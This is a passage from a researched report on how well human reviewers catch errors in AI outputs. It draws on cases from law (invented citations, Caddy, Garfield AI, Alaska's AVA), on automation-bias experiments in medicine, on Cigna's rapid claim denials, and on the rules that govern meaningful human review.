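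People whose job includes checking cases have also missed invented ones. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia in *Payne v. State* suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and set aside the trial court's order. The database entry names a judge as well as the prosecutor. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on decisions that do not exist.

Software can easily check whether every cited decision exists, and Charlotin has built a tool that does this. Checking whether a real decision supports the sentence that cites it is slower, because a lawyer has to read the decision. The database has a separate category for real cases that a filing misrepresents, and an automatic look-up would miss most of these.

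### Error rates of legal research tools

Legal publishers sell research tools that search a collection of real legal sources and give the passages they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a passage or apply it to the wrong situation.

The usual baseline for hallucination rates in legal AI tools is a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, who tested Lexis and Westlaw products in 2024 and published the final version in 2025. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, according to UNC Law Library. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the figures include answers that misdescribed real cases.

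Even the lower rate is high for a document that depends on several answers. If a memo relies on five answers and each independently has a 17% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are right is 39%. If each has a 33% chance of being wrong, that falls to 14%.

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, reported better results in October 2025. Three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT each answered roughly 80% of US legal research questions accurately, about ten percentage points more than lawyers who answered the same questions. The test did not include the Lexis and Westlaw products, so its results don't show how much those have improved since 2024. It also used a different measure, accuracy, and an answer can be inaccurate without containing anything made up.

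An error rate of around 20% is still far too high for a law firm to release answers unread. Suppose an error costs the firm $2,500, a check costs $40 and the reviewer gets 3% of the answers wrong. Under the rule for when review pays, the firm should check any answer with more than a 4.6% chance of error. It could skip some checks only if the tool's confidence scores identified a group of answers that are right more than 95% of the time.

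Courts are still finding invented cases in work done with specialist tools. Charlotin lists two such rulings in California on 28 April 2026 alone. In *Hill v. Workday*, a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, from the owner of Westlaw, had to pay $1,001 over one invented case and one misrepresented case. In *Chaney v. Transdev*, a lawyer who had used Lexis's assistant, Protégé, had to pay $2,500 over three invented cases. These rulings show that lawyers still need to look up the citations even if they subscribe to a legal database. The rulings can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many sound answers the same tools produced.

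### Caddy: a supervisor approves each answer

Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and other problems. Its trainee advisers used to send hard questions to an experienced supervisor by chat, but there were too few supervisors to keep up. A group of its offices near Manchester and the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence developed Caddy, which drafts an answer for the supervisor to check.

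Suppose a client wants to know why a benefit payment has stopped. Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes what happens next:

1. The adviser types the question into the office's chat program.
2. Caddy searches two sources, the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments, and approves or rejects it.
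4. If the supervisor approves it, the adviser gets the answer with the comments and explains it to the client.

If the supervisor rejects the draft, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments, according to the software's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. This is sensible, because a trainee who has read a fluent wrong answer may find it hard to forget, especially with a client waiting on the phone. But the supervisor still has to read the draft, and a busy supervisor may approve it too easily.

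In a randomised trial, 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to go to advisers without changes. An answer took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check, down from ten, according to *Caddy*, a government summary of the trial. Advisers with access to Caddy were twice as likely to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. The results come from more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

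The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors approved, though Stanford Justice Innovation treats it as the share that were correct. Supervisors may have approved some wrong answers and rejected some that were right but unclear. The advisers' confidence is even weaker evidence of quality, because a persuasive wrong answer would raise it too.

The time saved also depends on what happens to the other 20%. If the four minutes apply only to approved answers, and supervisors have to spend another 10 minutes answering the rest in the old way, the average is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14, or 6 minutes. The saving would then be 40% instead of 60%.

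Longer documents may need more correction. The Money Advice Trust, a British debt charity, tested AI drafts of the letters that confirm what an adviser has told a client. Advisers could send just over 45% of more than 500 letters unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. The drafts still save time if writing a letter from scratch takes much longer, but the adviser has to read every letter closely to find out how much editing it needs.

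By September 2026 more than 40 Citizens Advice offices were using Caddy and over 70 were waiting for it, according to the government's *Building better frontline services*. The aim is to reach all 250 offices. Advisers gave it a 90% approval rating, which measures how much they like the tool and cannot be compared with the supervisors' 80%.

The same page describes human checks "when needed", although Citizens Advice's original principles required a supervisor to review every answer. Relaxing that requirement would fit its plans from 2025. Supervisors had again become a bottleneck, and Citizens Advice was considering letting experienced advisers approve low-risk answers themselves, as some advisers wanted. It also planned to build a bank of checked answers that could be sent without further review and perhaps, eventually, straight to clients.

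A bank of checked answers would save supervisors from reading the same reply repeatedly, but someone would still have to check that the stored answer fits the client's situation. A reply about how savings affect a benefit might be right for a single person and wrong for a couple, and vague questions already caused poor answers in the pilot. Stored answers would also need updating whenever the rules changed.

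### Garfield AI: from every document to a sample

Unlike Caddy, whose answers go to an adviser, Garfield AI produces documents that go to opponents and courts. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the regulator for England and Wales, authorised Garfield as the first law firm to provide its services purely through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court.

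The client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, the system checks whether the claim is still within the legal time limit and whether the debtor seems able to pay. It can then draft a reminder, a formal letter before legal action, a court claim, and the trial documents.

The SRA lists several safeguards in its announcement. The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for all its outputs, and the firm must have insurance.

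The ban on case law has little effect on Garfield as long as it handles simple debts, where the dispute is usually about the invoice and the contract. It would limit Garfield much more in areas of law where earlier decisions matter more.

Client approval catches only some kinds of error. A plumber knows whether he finished the job and what he charged, so he can correct those facts in a letter. He probably cannot tell whether the letter meets the court's requirements. A lawyer has to check that, or the firm has to trust the system to get it right.

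At launch, the firm's founder, the litigator Philip Young, monitored every document the system generated. Once he was confident in them, he planned to move to a "risk-based sampling approach". Garfield's prices make sampling hard to avoid. It charges £2 for a reminder and £7.50 for a letter before action. If a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour, £7.50 pays for three minutes, which is barely enough to read the letter and the invoice.

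Sampling by risk makes sense for this work because a clumsy reminder does little harm, while a missed deadline could lose a £10,000 claim. The firm could read every reply to a counterclaim and very few reminders. As with prescriptions in Utah, though, even if the firm found no serious errors in a few hundred documents, the error rate could still be about 1%.

In just over a year, clients started more than 600 claims and Garfield recovered or resolved more than £500,000, according to Garfield's own figures, cited by Slaughter and May. In May 2026 Garfield won its first trial. The judge awarded a freelance consultant the full £7,000 she had claimed in unpaid fees and dismissed a counterclaim (Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*). Owens (2026) writes in *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that Garfield prepared every document, including the witness statements,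 without a human lawyer. A junior barrister argued the case in court, and the Law Gazette reports that the firm hired him only shortly before the trial.

If Owens's account is exact, no solicitor approved those documents before the court received them. The win shows they were good enough for one three-hour hearing, but it is little evidence of how often Garfield makes mistakes, particularly in letters that never reach a judge. A debtor who pays after receiving a faulty letter may never find out about the fault.

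### Alaska's probate assistant: answers withheld by subject

People who represent themselves have no lawyer to approve what an AI tells them. Alaska's courts built a chatbot, the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), for those who have to settle the estate of someone who has died. It launched in January 2026 after repeated delays, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers.

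The Alaska Court System's virtual assistant, AVA, draws only on the court's own self-help pages and links to the ones it used. *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* says the assistant cannot tell people what to do in their case, predict the outcome, look at documents or answer questions about other areas of law. AVA should answer a woman who asks which form she needs to take charge of her father's estate, but not if she asks whether to fight her brother's claim to the house. She may need help with the second question much more, but the answer depends on facts that AVA does not have and on a judgement that the court, as a neutral body, should not make for her.

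Nobody approves AVA's answers before users see them, so the court's staff tested it in advance. They wrote 91 questions that users might ask, put each one to AVA, recorded the answer, and judged its accuracy and clarity. LawDroid, which built the chatbot with the court, then corrected it. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes early tests in which AVA inferred incorrect legal principles. The developers responded by vetting every reference and response in AVA's collection.

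The main cost was staff time. In *Chatbots for justice*, Runyon (2025) lists a team of a court administrator, a chief technology officer, a webmaster and two or three staff attorneys, and says a first project often takes about 30% of each person's time. For five or six people, that equals 1.5 to 1.8 full-time jobs. In an earlier article, Runyon gives a much lower minimum of 30% of one person's time for the legal content and 30% of another's for the technical work. The language model costs very little by comparison. For Beagle+, a legal chatbot in British Columbia, it has never cost more than $75 a month.

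After several rounds, the Alaskan team cut the 91 questions to 15 for continued checks. A short list is practical because someone has to reread the answers whenever the model or the court's web pages change. It is better for noticing that an update has broken something than for estimating how often AVA is wrong. Even if the 15 were a random selection of users' questions, 15 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%. Beagle+'s developers report that repeated testing brought it to 99% accuracy, but establishing that figure would take hundreds of checked conversations.

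The Alaskan court also keeps transcripts, which it may give to an outside organisation to audit, and tells users to check each answer against the linked pages. Users can do this without knowing the law if the page is clear. But those willing to read the page carefully have less need for a chatbot, and those who struggle with it are the least able to check the answer. An audit focused on higher-risk conversations, as Runyon recommends, would therefore do more to protect them.

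### Document review in litigation

Lawyers long ago stopped reading every document to decide what to hand over in a lawsuit. Each side may have to produce the relevant documents it holds, and a large company can hold millions of emails. In 2012 a federal judge in New York approved using software to rank documents by relevance, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, and an English court did the same in 2016.

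Lawyers begin by marking a batch of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns from these labels and scores every other document. As the lawyers read and label more documents, the classifier learns from them and its scores improve.

They can choose the next batch from documents with scores near the middle, which are the most useful for training the classifier where the boundary lies, or from those with the highest scores, which are the most likely to be relevant. Cormack and Grossman found in 2014 that reading the highest-scoring documents generally turned up more of the relevant material than reading the middle-scoring ones for the same effort. Some newer products need fewer labels at the start because they use a language model to apply a written description of the case. With any of these methods, a lawyer has to decide whether a document with a middling score is relevant.

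Suppose a company has 100,000 emails and its lawyers handle them as follows.

| Relevance score | Emails | What the lawyers read | Relevant emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 10,000 | All, mainly to hold back confidential legal advice | 9,000 |
| 20–80% | 10,000 | All, to decide whether they are relevant | 3,000 |
| Below 20% | 80,000 | A random 1,000 | 10 in the sample |

In the sample, 1% of the emails are relevant, so the whole bottom group should contain about 800 relevant emails. The lawyers found 12,000 relevant ones in the other two groups, out of an estimated total of 12,800. Their *recall*, the share of relevant emails they found, is therefore about 94%. Because the sample is small, the bottom group could plausibly contain from about 380 to 1,470 relevant emails, which puts recall between 89% and 97%.

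At 50 emails an hour, the lawyers save 1,580 hours by leaving 79,000 unread. In the middle group, they read about three emails to find each relevant one. In the bottom group, they would have to read about a hundred, which would take two hours. American courts expect the effort to be in proportion to the case, so a judge might well accept stopping here if the dispute is about a modest sum.

The lawyers still read every high-scoring email because handing over confidential legal advice can cause harm that is hard to undo. A missed email usually matters much less, since thousands of others contain the same information.

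Occasionally, though, a missed email decides the case. If managers called a bribe "the birthday cake", the software could give their emails a very low score, and the lawyers could not detect this from an estimate of 94% recall. They should therefore read the ten relevant emails in the sample, not just count them. If all ten are routine copies of documents they already have, the other 790 are probably similar. If one mentions "the birthday cake", they need to search for that phrase and run the ranking again.

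## How well reviewers catch errors

Every kind of review relies on a person noticing wrong outputs. In experiments, trained professionals often miss errors in AI outputs, and some accept a wrong output even after reaching the right answer themselves.

### Automation bias and other causes of missed errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it rarely fails. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, warns that clinicians may catch fewer of the remaining errors as AI becomes more reliable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes both problems to how people divide their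 attention.

Suppose an AI drafts a reply telling a parent that their child has a stomach bug, when the symptoms point to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. If the doctor sends the draft, one possible explanation is automation bias, meaning that the doctor would have recognised the danger from the parent's message alone but relaxed on seeing a plausible reply. The doctor might instead have been too tired to notice the danger, with or without a draft, or too rushed, with 30 seconds per message when two minutes might have been enough.

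Trusting the system can also be reasonable. Suppose it is right about 95% of such messages, the doctor alone would be right about 85%, and the doctor cannot tell which drafts are wrong. Sending every draft then causes about 5 errors per 100 messages instead of 15. Trust becomes automation bias when the doctor accepts a draft despite available information, such as a mention of constant thirst, that should have raised doubts about it.

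To separate automation bias from haste and tiredness, an experiment has to compare reviewers who see a correct AI output, an incorrect one or none, and also vary how much time they have. Few experiments do all of this, so some results that researchers attribute to automation bias may be partly due to the other two causes.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information that did not come from the system. The Utah physicians who saw only what Doctronic's AI had collected could not have known about a missing kidney test. A reviewer also needs enough time to use that information and enough skill to recognise the error.

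Reviewers' authority to overrule the system also matters, and a formal right may not be enough. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancerous. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. Accepting the flag is therefore easier and safer for the doctor, even when it is worse for the patient.

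Finally, reviewers need feedback to learn which kinds of output to distrust. A lender eventually learns which approved borrowers defaulted, but a doctor who sends a faulty message may never hear what happened to the patient.

### Experiments with wrong outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

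| Radiologists' experience | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap is very large, but it reflects both the help radiologists got from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. A wrong grade also does not always mean a missed cancer. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the results don't apply directly to a real clinic.

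Experience protected readers better against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers called those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that experts are immune to such errors.

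Written drafts are harder to check than a mark on a scan, because the error may be something the draft leaves out. In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five doctors noticed that one draft had mistaken a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, and only one corrected all four errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, while 90% said the drafts were trustworthy, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

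That miss rate would change the earlier calculations of when a review is worth its cost, which used reviewer error rates (*h*) of 3% and 10%. If 45% of flagged outputs are wrong and reviewers miss two thirds of those errors, *h* is at least 30%.

In real clinics, staff seem less willing to use such drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes similarly low use in other pilots, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used. Blind acceptance therefore seems less common than in the simulation, but an edited draft can still contain an error. Correcting a draft may also take a doctor longer than writing the reply, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time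 When Writing to Patients* (2026).

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They then diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after adjustment. If the errors did not affect their scores on the other three cases, the loss on the three faulty ones was about 28 points.

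### Who was right first

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded doctors' answers before showing them the AI's. The 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease. For each question, they then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them, and could change their own answers. The table, calculated from the published results, divides the 736 decisions by who was right at first.

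| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

Seeing CORA's answers raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the doctors were poor at catching its errors. In the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, they were right 48 times before they saw its answer and 31 times, about a third, afterwards. When a doctor's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, the doctor never went on to find the right one.

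Doctors were more willing to change their minds when they thought a citation supported CORA's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's, compared with 2 of 25 if they saw no support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the questions with persuasive citations may also have been harder. The result is still a concern for legal research tools, where a real source can seem to support a claim that it does not.

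People in other professions also follow wrong outputs. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues included a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to give a convincing wrong answer. About 84% of consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. In a study reported by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but this may make reviewers less watchful. In an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua with 181 recruiters, those with a more accurate AI judged applicants less accurately than those with a weaker one.

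### Trust over several years

Most experiments last about an hour, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American health system who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. In the first year after the AI was introduced, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year, they rejected 12%.

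Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them. Agreement rates alone cannot show which happened, because they do not measure whether the radiologist or the flag was right. Patient deaths did not change noticeably, which is reassuring, although deaths are a crude measure of diagnostic errors.

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor measure of how carefully they review. Radiologists who moved their cursor over about a quarter of the AI's alerts accepted 91% of the clots it flagged. The acceptance rate was 81% both for those who checked only 8% of alerts this way and for those who checked 45%. Some radiologists may disagree because they ignore the system, and others because they examine its findings closely.

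### The case for giving each case to a person or a machine

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether AI predictions help radiologists. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays using either the image alone or the image with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest specialists provided the standard for comparison.

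The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Confident predictions that a disease was absent improved accuracy, but uncertain predictions reduced it. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought the radiologists' assessments 4% closer to the standard.

Agarwal and colleagues found two mistakes in how radiologists used the predictions. They gave them too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. In the model that best fitted their behaviour,

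new odds of disease = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. Suppose 15% of patients have a disease and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance of having it. Taken alone, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds by about 3.8. But the radiologist has seen the same shadow on the X-ray as the AI and already puts the chance at 50%. The formula gives new odds of about 1.4, or 59%. The radiologist has become more confident of disease after seeing a lower estimate, because they have counted the shadow twice.

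Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. At $10 per human reading, the AI should decide almost all cases if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half. Either way, most cases should go to the AI alone or a radiologist alone. The AI alone did better than assisted radiologists when it was confident, and radiologists alone did better than the AI when it was uncertain.

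This conflicts with the argument of Pugnana and colleagues that a person and a model can each have half of the relevant facts. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who combined both perfectly would be more accurate than the AI, but the radiologists in the experiment did not combine the evidence that well. They were also new to the tool, which was based on a 2019 model, so training and experience might improve the result.

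In more recent trials, language models helped doctors on average, but doctors using CORA in the skin disease study were less accurate (82.6%) than CORA alone (87.5%). Exam-style questions put doctors at a disadvantage because they leave out what a doctor could learn by examining the patient.

### Whether the reviewer should judge first

A common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* suggests that this may reduce bias and help doctors keep their skills.

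*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors do better when they see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own answers. Seventy American doctors worked on up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs. The group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The group that answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The final three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, though the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

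There is no sign that judging first improved the doctors' results in the trial. But the AI scored 87% alone and the researchers planted no errors, so a doctor could do well by agreeing with it. The trial therefore does not show which order is better for catching mistakes.

The process for getting a second opinion was flawed because doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The AI's analysis was meant to be independent, but it apparently copied the doctor's answers. In a sample of these cases, it included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A clinic can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer.

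Judging first also does not strongly protect reviewers when the AI is wrong. The doctors in the CORA study all answered first but still gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that CORA contradicted. Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists judge first in one part of their experiment and found no evidence that the order affected diagnostic quality.

The main benefit of having reviewers record their own answer before seeing the system's may be the record itself. Chanda and colleagues could count how often doctors gave up a right answer only because they had the doctors' first answers. An organisation could use such a record to learn which cases its reviewers handle better than the system, which is the data required for learning to defer. However, this approach would save little time because the reviewer has to do the whole task first. A clinic could limit the extra work by requiring a first judgement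 on only a random share of cases.

### Planted errors

An organisation can mix outputs with known errors into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Similarly, software at airports inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. The planted errors give reviewers feedback and make errors less rare in the queue.

Rarity makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In a 2005 laboratory experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later work, short bursts of images with many targets and full feedback reduced the misses. This suggests that planted errors could help reviewers of AI outputs too, although searching images differs from reading a legal answer.

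Suppose a reviewer handles 200 outputs a day, two of which contain planted errors. After 20 working days, they have seen 40 planted errors and missed ten. Their miss rate is about 25%, with a plausible range of roughly 14% to 40%. This estimate is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses most errors, but not to rank two good reviewers.

The trials with faulty AI advice planted errors only to measure how well reviewers perform, so it remains unproven that planting errors improves review in medicine or law. Planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches invented drug names may still miss a plausible drug that is wrong for the patient. Staff must also remove each planted error before it can reach a patient or client.

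### Second reviewers

If two reviewers each miss two thirds of errors, and do so independently, 44% of errors will get past both. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Fifteen of the 20 doctors in Biro's experiment missed the child's ketoacidosis. If two of them, chosen at random, had read the draft separately, both would have missed it 55% of the time.

A second reviewer is more useful if they have different information or expertise from the first. A pharmacist may notice a dangerous dose in a message that two family doctors would approve. The second reviewer should not know that the first has approved the output, since knowing this could make them less careful.

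### Reasons from the reviewer or the system

Requiring reviewers to give reasons should slow them down and make careless approvals easier to find later. But if they must give reasons only for rejections, as in Toro-Tobon's thyroid example, the rule encourages them to agree. An organisation could instead require a short reason for a random sample of approvals. Each reason would have to name a fact in the file that supports the output, rather than just say that the reviewer agrees.

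Another remedy is to show reviewers the system's reasons, but the results are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning from a language model, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning gives reviewers more to check than a list does, because they can look for a false step.

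There is more direct evidence for warnings from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal based on ratings from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well on real errors, because several models can make the same mistake.

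### Limits on caseload

Reviewers' time is easier to manage than their attention. If a proper review takes three minutes, a reviewer with six hours a day can do 120. If the system sends 400, the reviewer has 54 seconds for each, and nothing else on this list would make up for that.

Accuracy can also fall during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% late in the morning. That drop would give 11 more of every 100 healthy women a false alarm. Fatigue may not explain all of it, but it is a reason to limit the length of sessions as well as daily totals.

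Mou and colleagues developed a system that tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and sends them fewer cases when it drops. The system did better than ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated experts. To use it, a hospital would have to find out quickly whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right, and for many diagnoses it cannot. A fixed limit on cases per reviewer doesn't require this data, but it makes the queue longer unless the organisation hires more reviewers or flags fewer cases.

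### Reviews of 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the US health insurer Cigna used software to check certain claims against a list of the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, the software prepared a denial and a company doctor signed it. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

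The doctors spent about 100 hours in total on about 300,000 claims, or 1.2 seconds per claim. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours. The doctors could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

Cigna replied that the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. If a policy never covers a test for a certain diagnosis, reading the file may change nothing. But a patient may have a second condition that justifies the test, and a doctor can discover that only by reading the file. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a class action over the denials to proceed.

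Cigna's case is a hard test of rules on human review because the reviewers were qualified doctors with formal authority to disagree. European and British rules do not apply to these American claims, but one can still ask whether the same practice would comply with them.

### What the rules would say about such a reviewer

British data protection law would probably not count a doctor's sign-off as human review if the doctor never opened the file. Since February 2026, the law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant facts, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. A doctor who never opens the file considers no other facts. There is no minimum review time, so it would be harder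 to judge whether a reviewer who takes 20 seconds and glances at one page is meaningfully involved.

A decision that fails the British test can still be legal, but it must follow the rules for automated decisions, which include the person's right to contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on health data, which would include most decisions on medical claims.

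Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For uses such as credit scoring, these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, it has postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

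Article 14 of the EU AI Act might not rule out a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on each file. Even if a supplier provides clear warnings and an override button, a user could still approve everything in batches. An authority could argue that such oversight is not effective, but the Act does not set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to read each file. It explicitly requires extra checking only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

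The Act may not apply. It excludes simple systems that only carry out rules written by people, which is how Cigna describes its software. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not clearly cover the handling of private claims. The list also includes AI that helps judges, but not ordinary legal advice to clients.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as insurance and credit without human review. Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, requires a qualified professional to review legal, medical, insurance and financial outputs in consumer-facing uses before they are final.

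Cigna's doctors might satisfy a literal reading of both companies' terms, since they were licensed and approved each denial. OpenAI could object that this wasn't "appropriate involvement", but neither company says what a reviewer must read. An AI company also can't easily find out what reviewers read, because the review usually takes place in the customer's own software.

A California law in force since January 2025 is more specific. When a health insurer uses AI to help decide whether treatment is medically necessary, only a competent licensed professional may deny it. That person must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Because the law names what a reviewer must consider, a regulator can look for evidence that they did. A log showing that the doctor never opened the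 medical history would be strong evidence of a violation, even without a minimum review time.

### Whether review mainly shifts the blame

Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who often cannot see how a system reached its output and have little time to investigate. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The legal scholar Ben Green added in 2022 that promising human oversight can help an organisation justify a flawed system. He proposed that public bodies first show that people can perform the oversight they promise.

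The experiments support much of this criticism. If doctors miss two thirds of the errors in drafted messages, a hospital should not treat their approval as proof that a message is safe, or blame each miss on one careless doctor. In the test of g-AMIE, physicians' edits even made the diagnoses worse more often than better.

Reviewers do stop harmful outputs. In the London breast-screening study, arbitrators overruled the AI for far more women without cancer than women with it. In Utah, physicians identified 13 renewals that raised safety concerns. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, but only 12 of those readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists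 could examine the tissue themselves, unlike a doctor who has only a drafted message.

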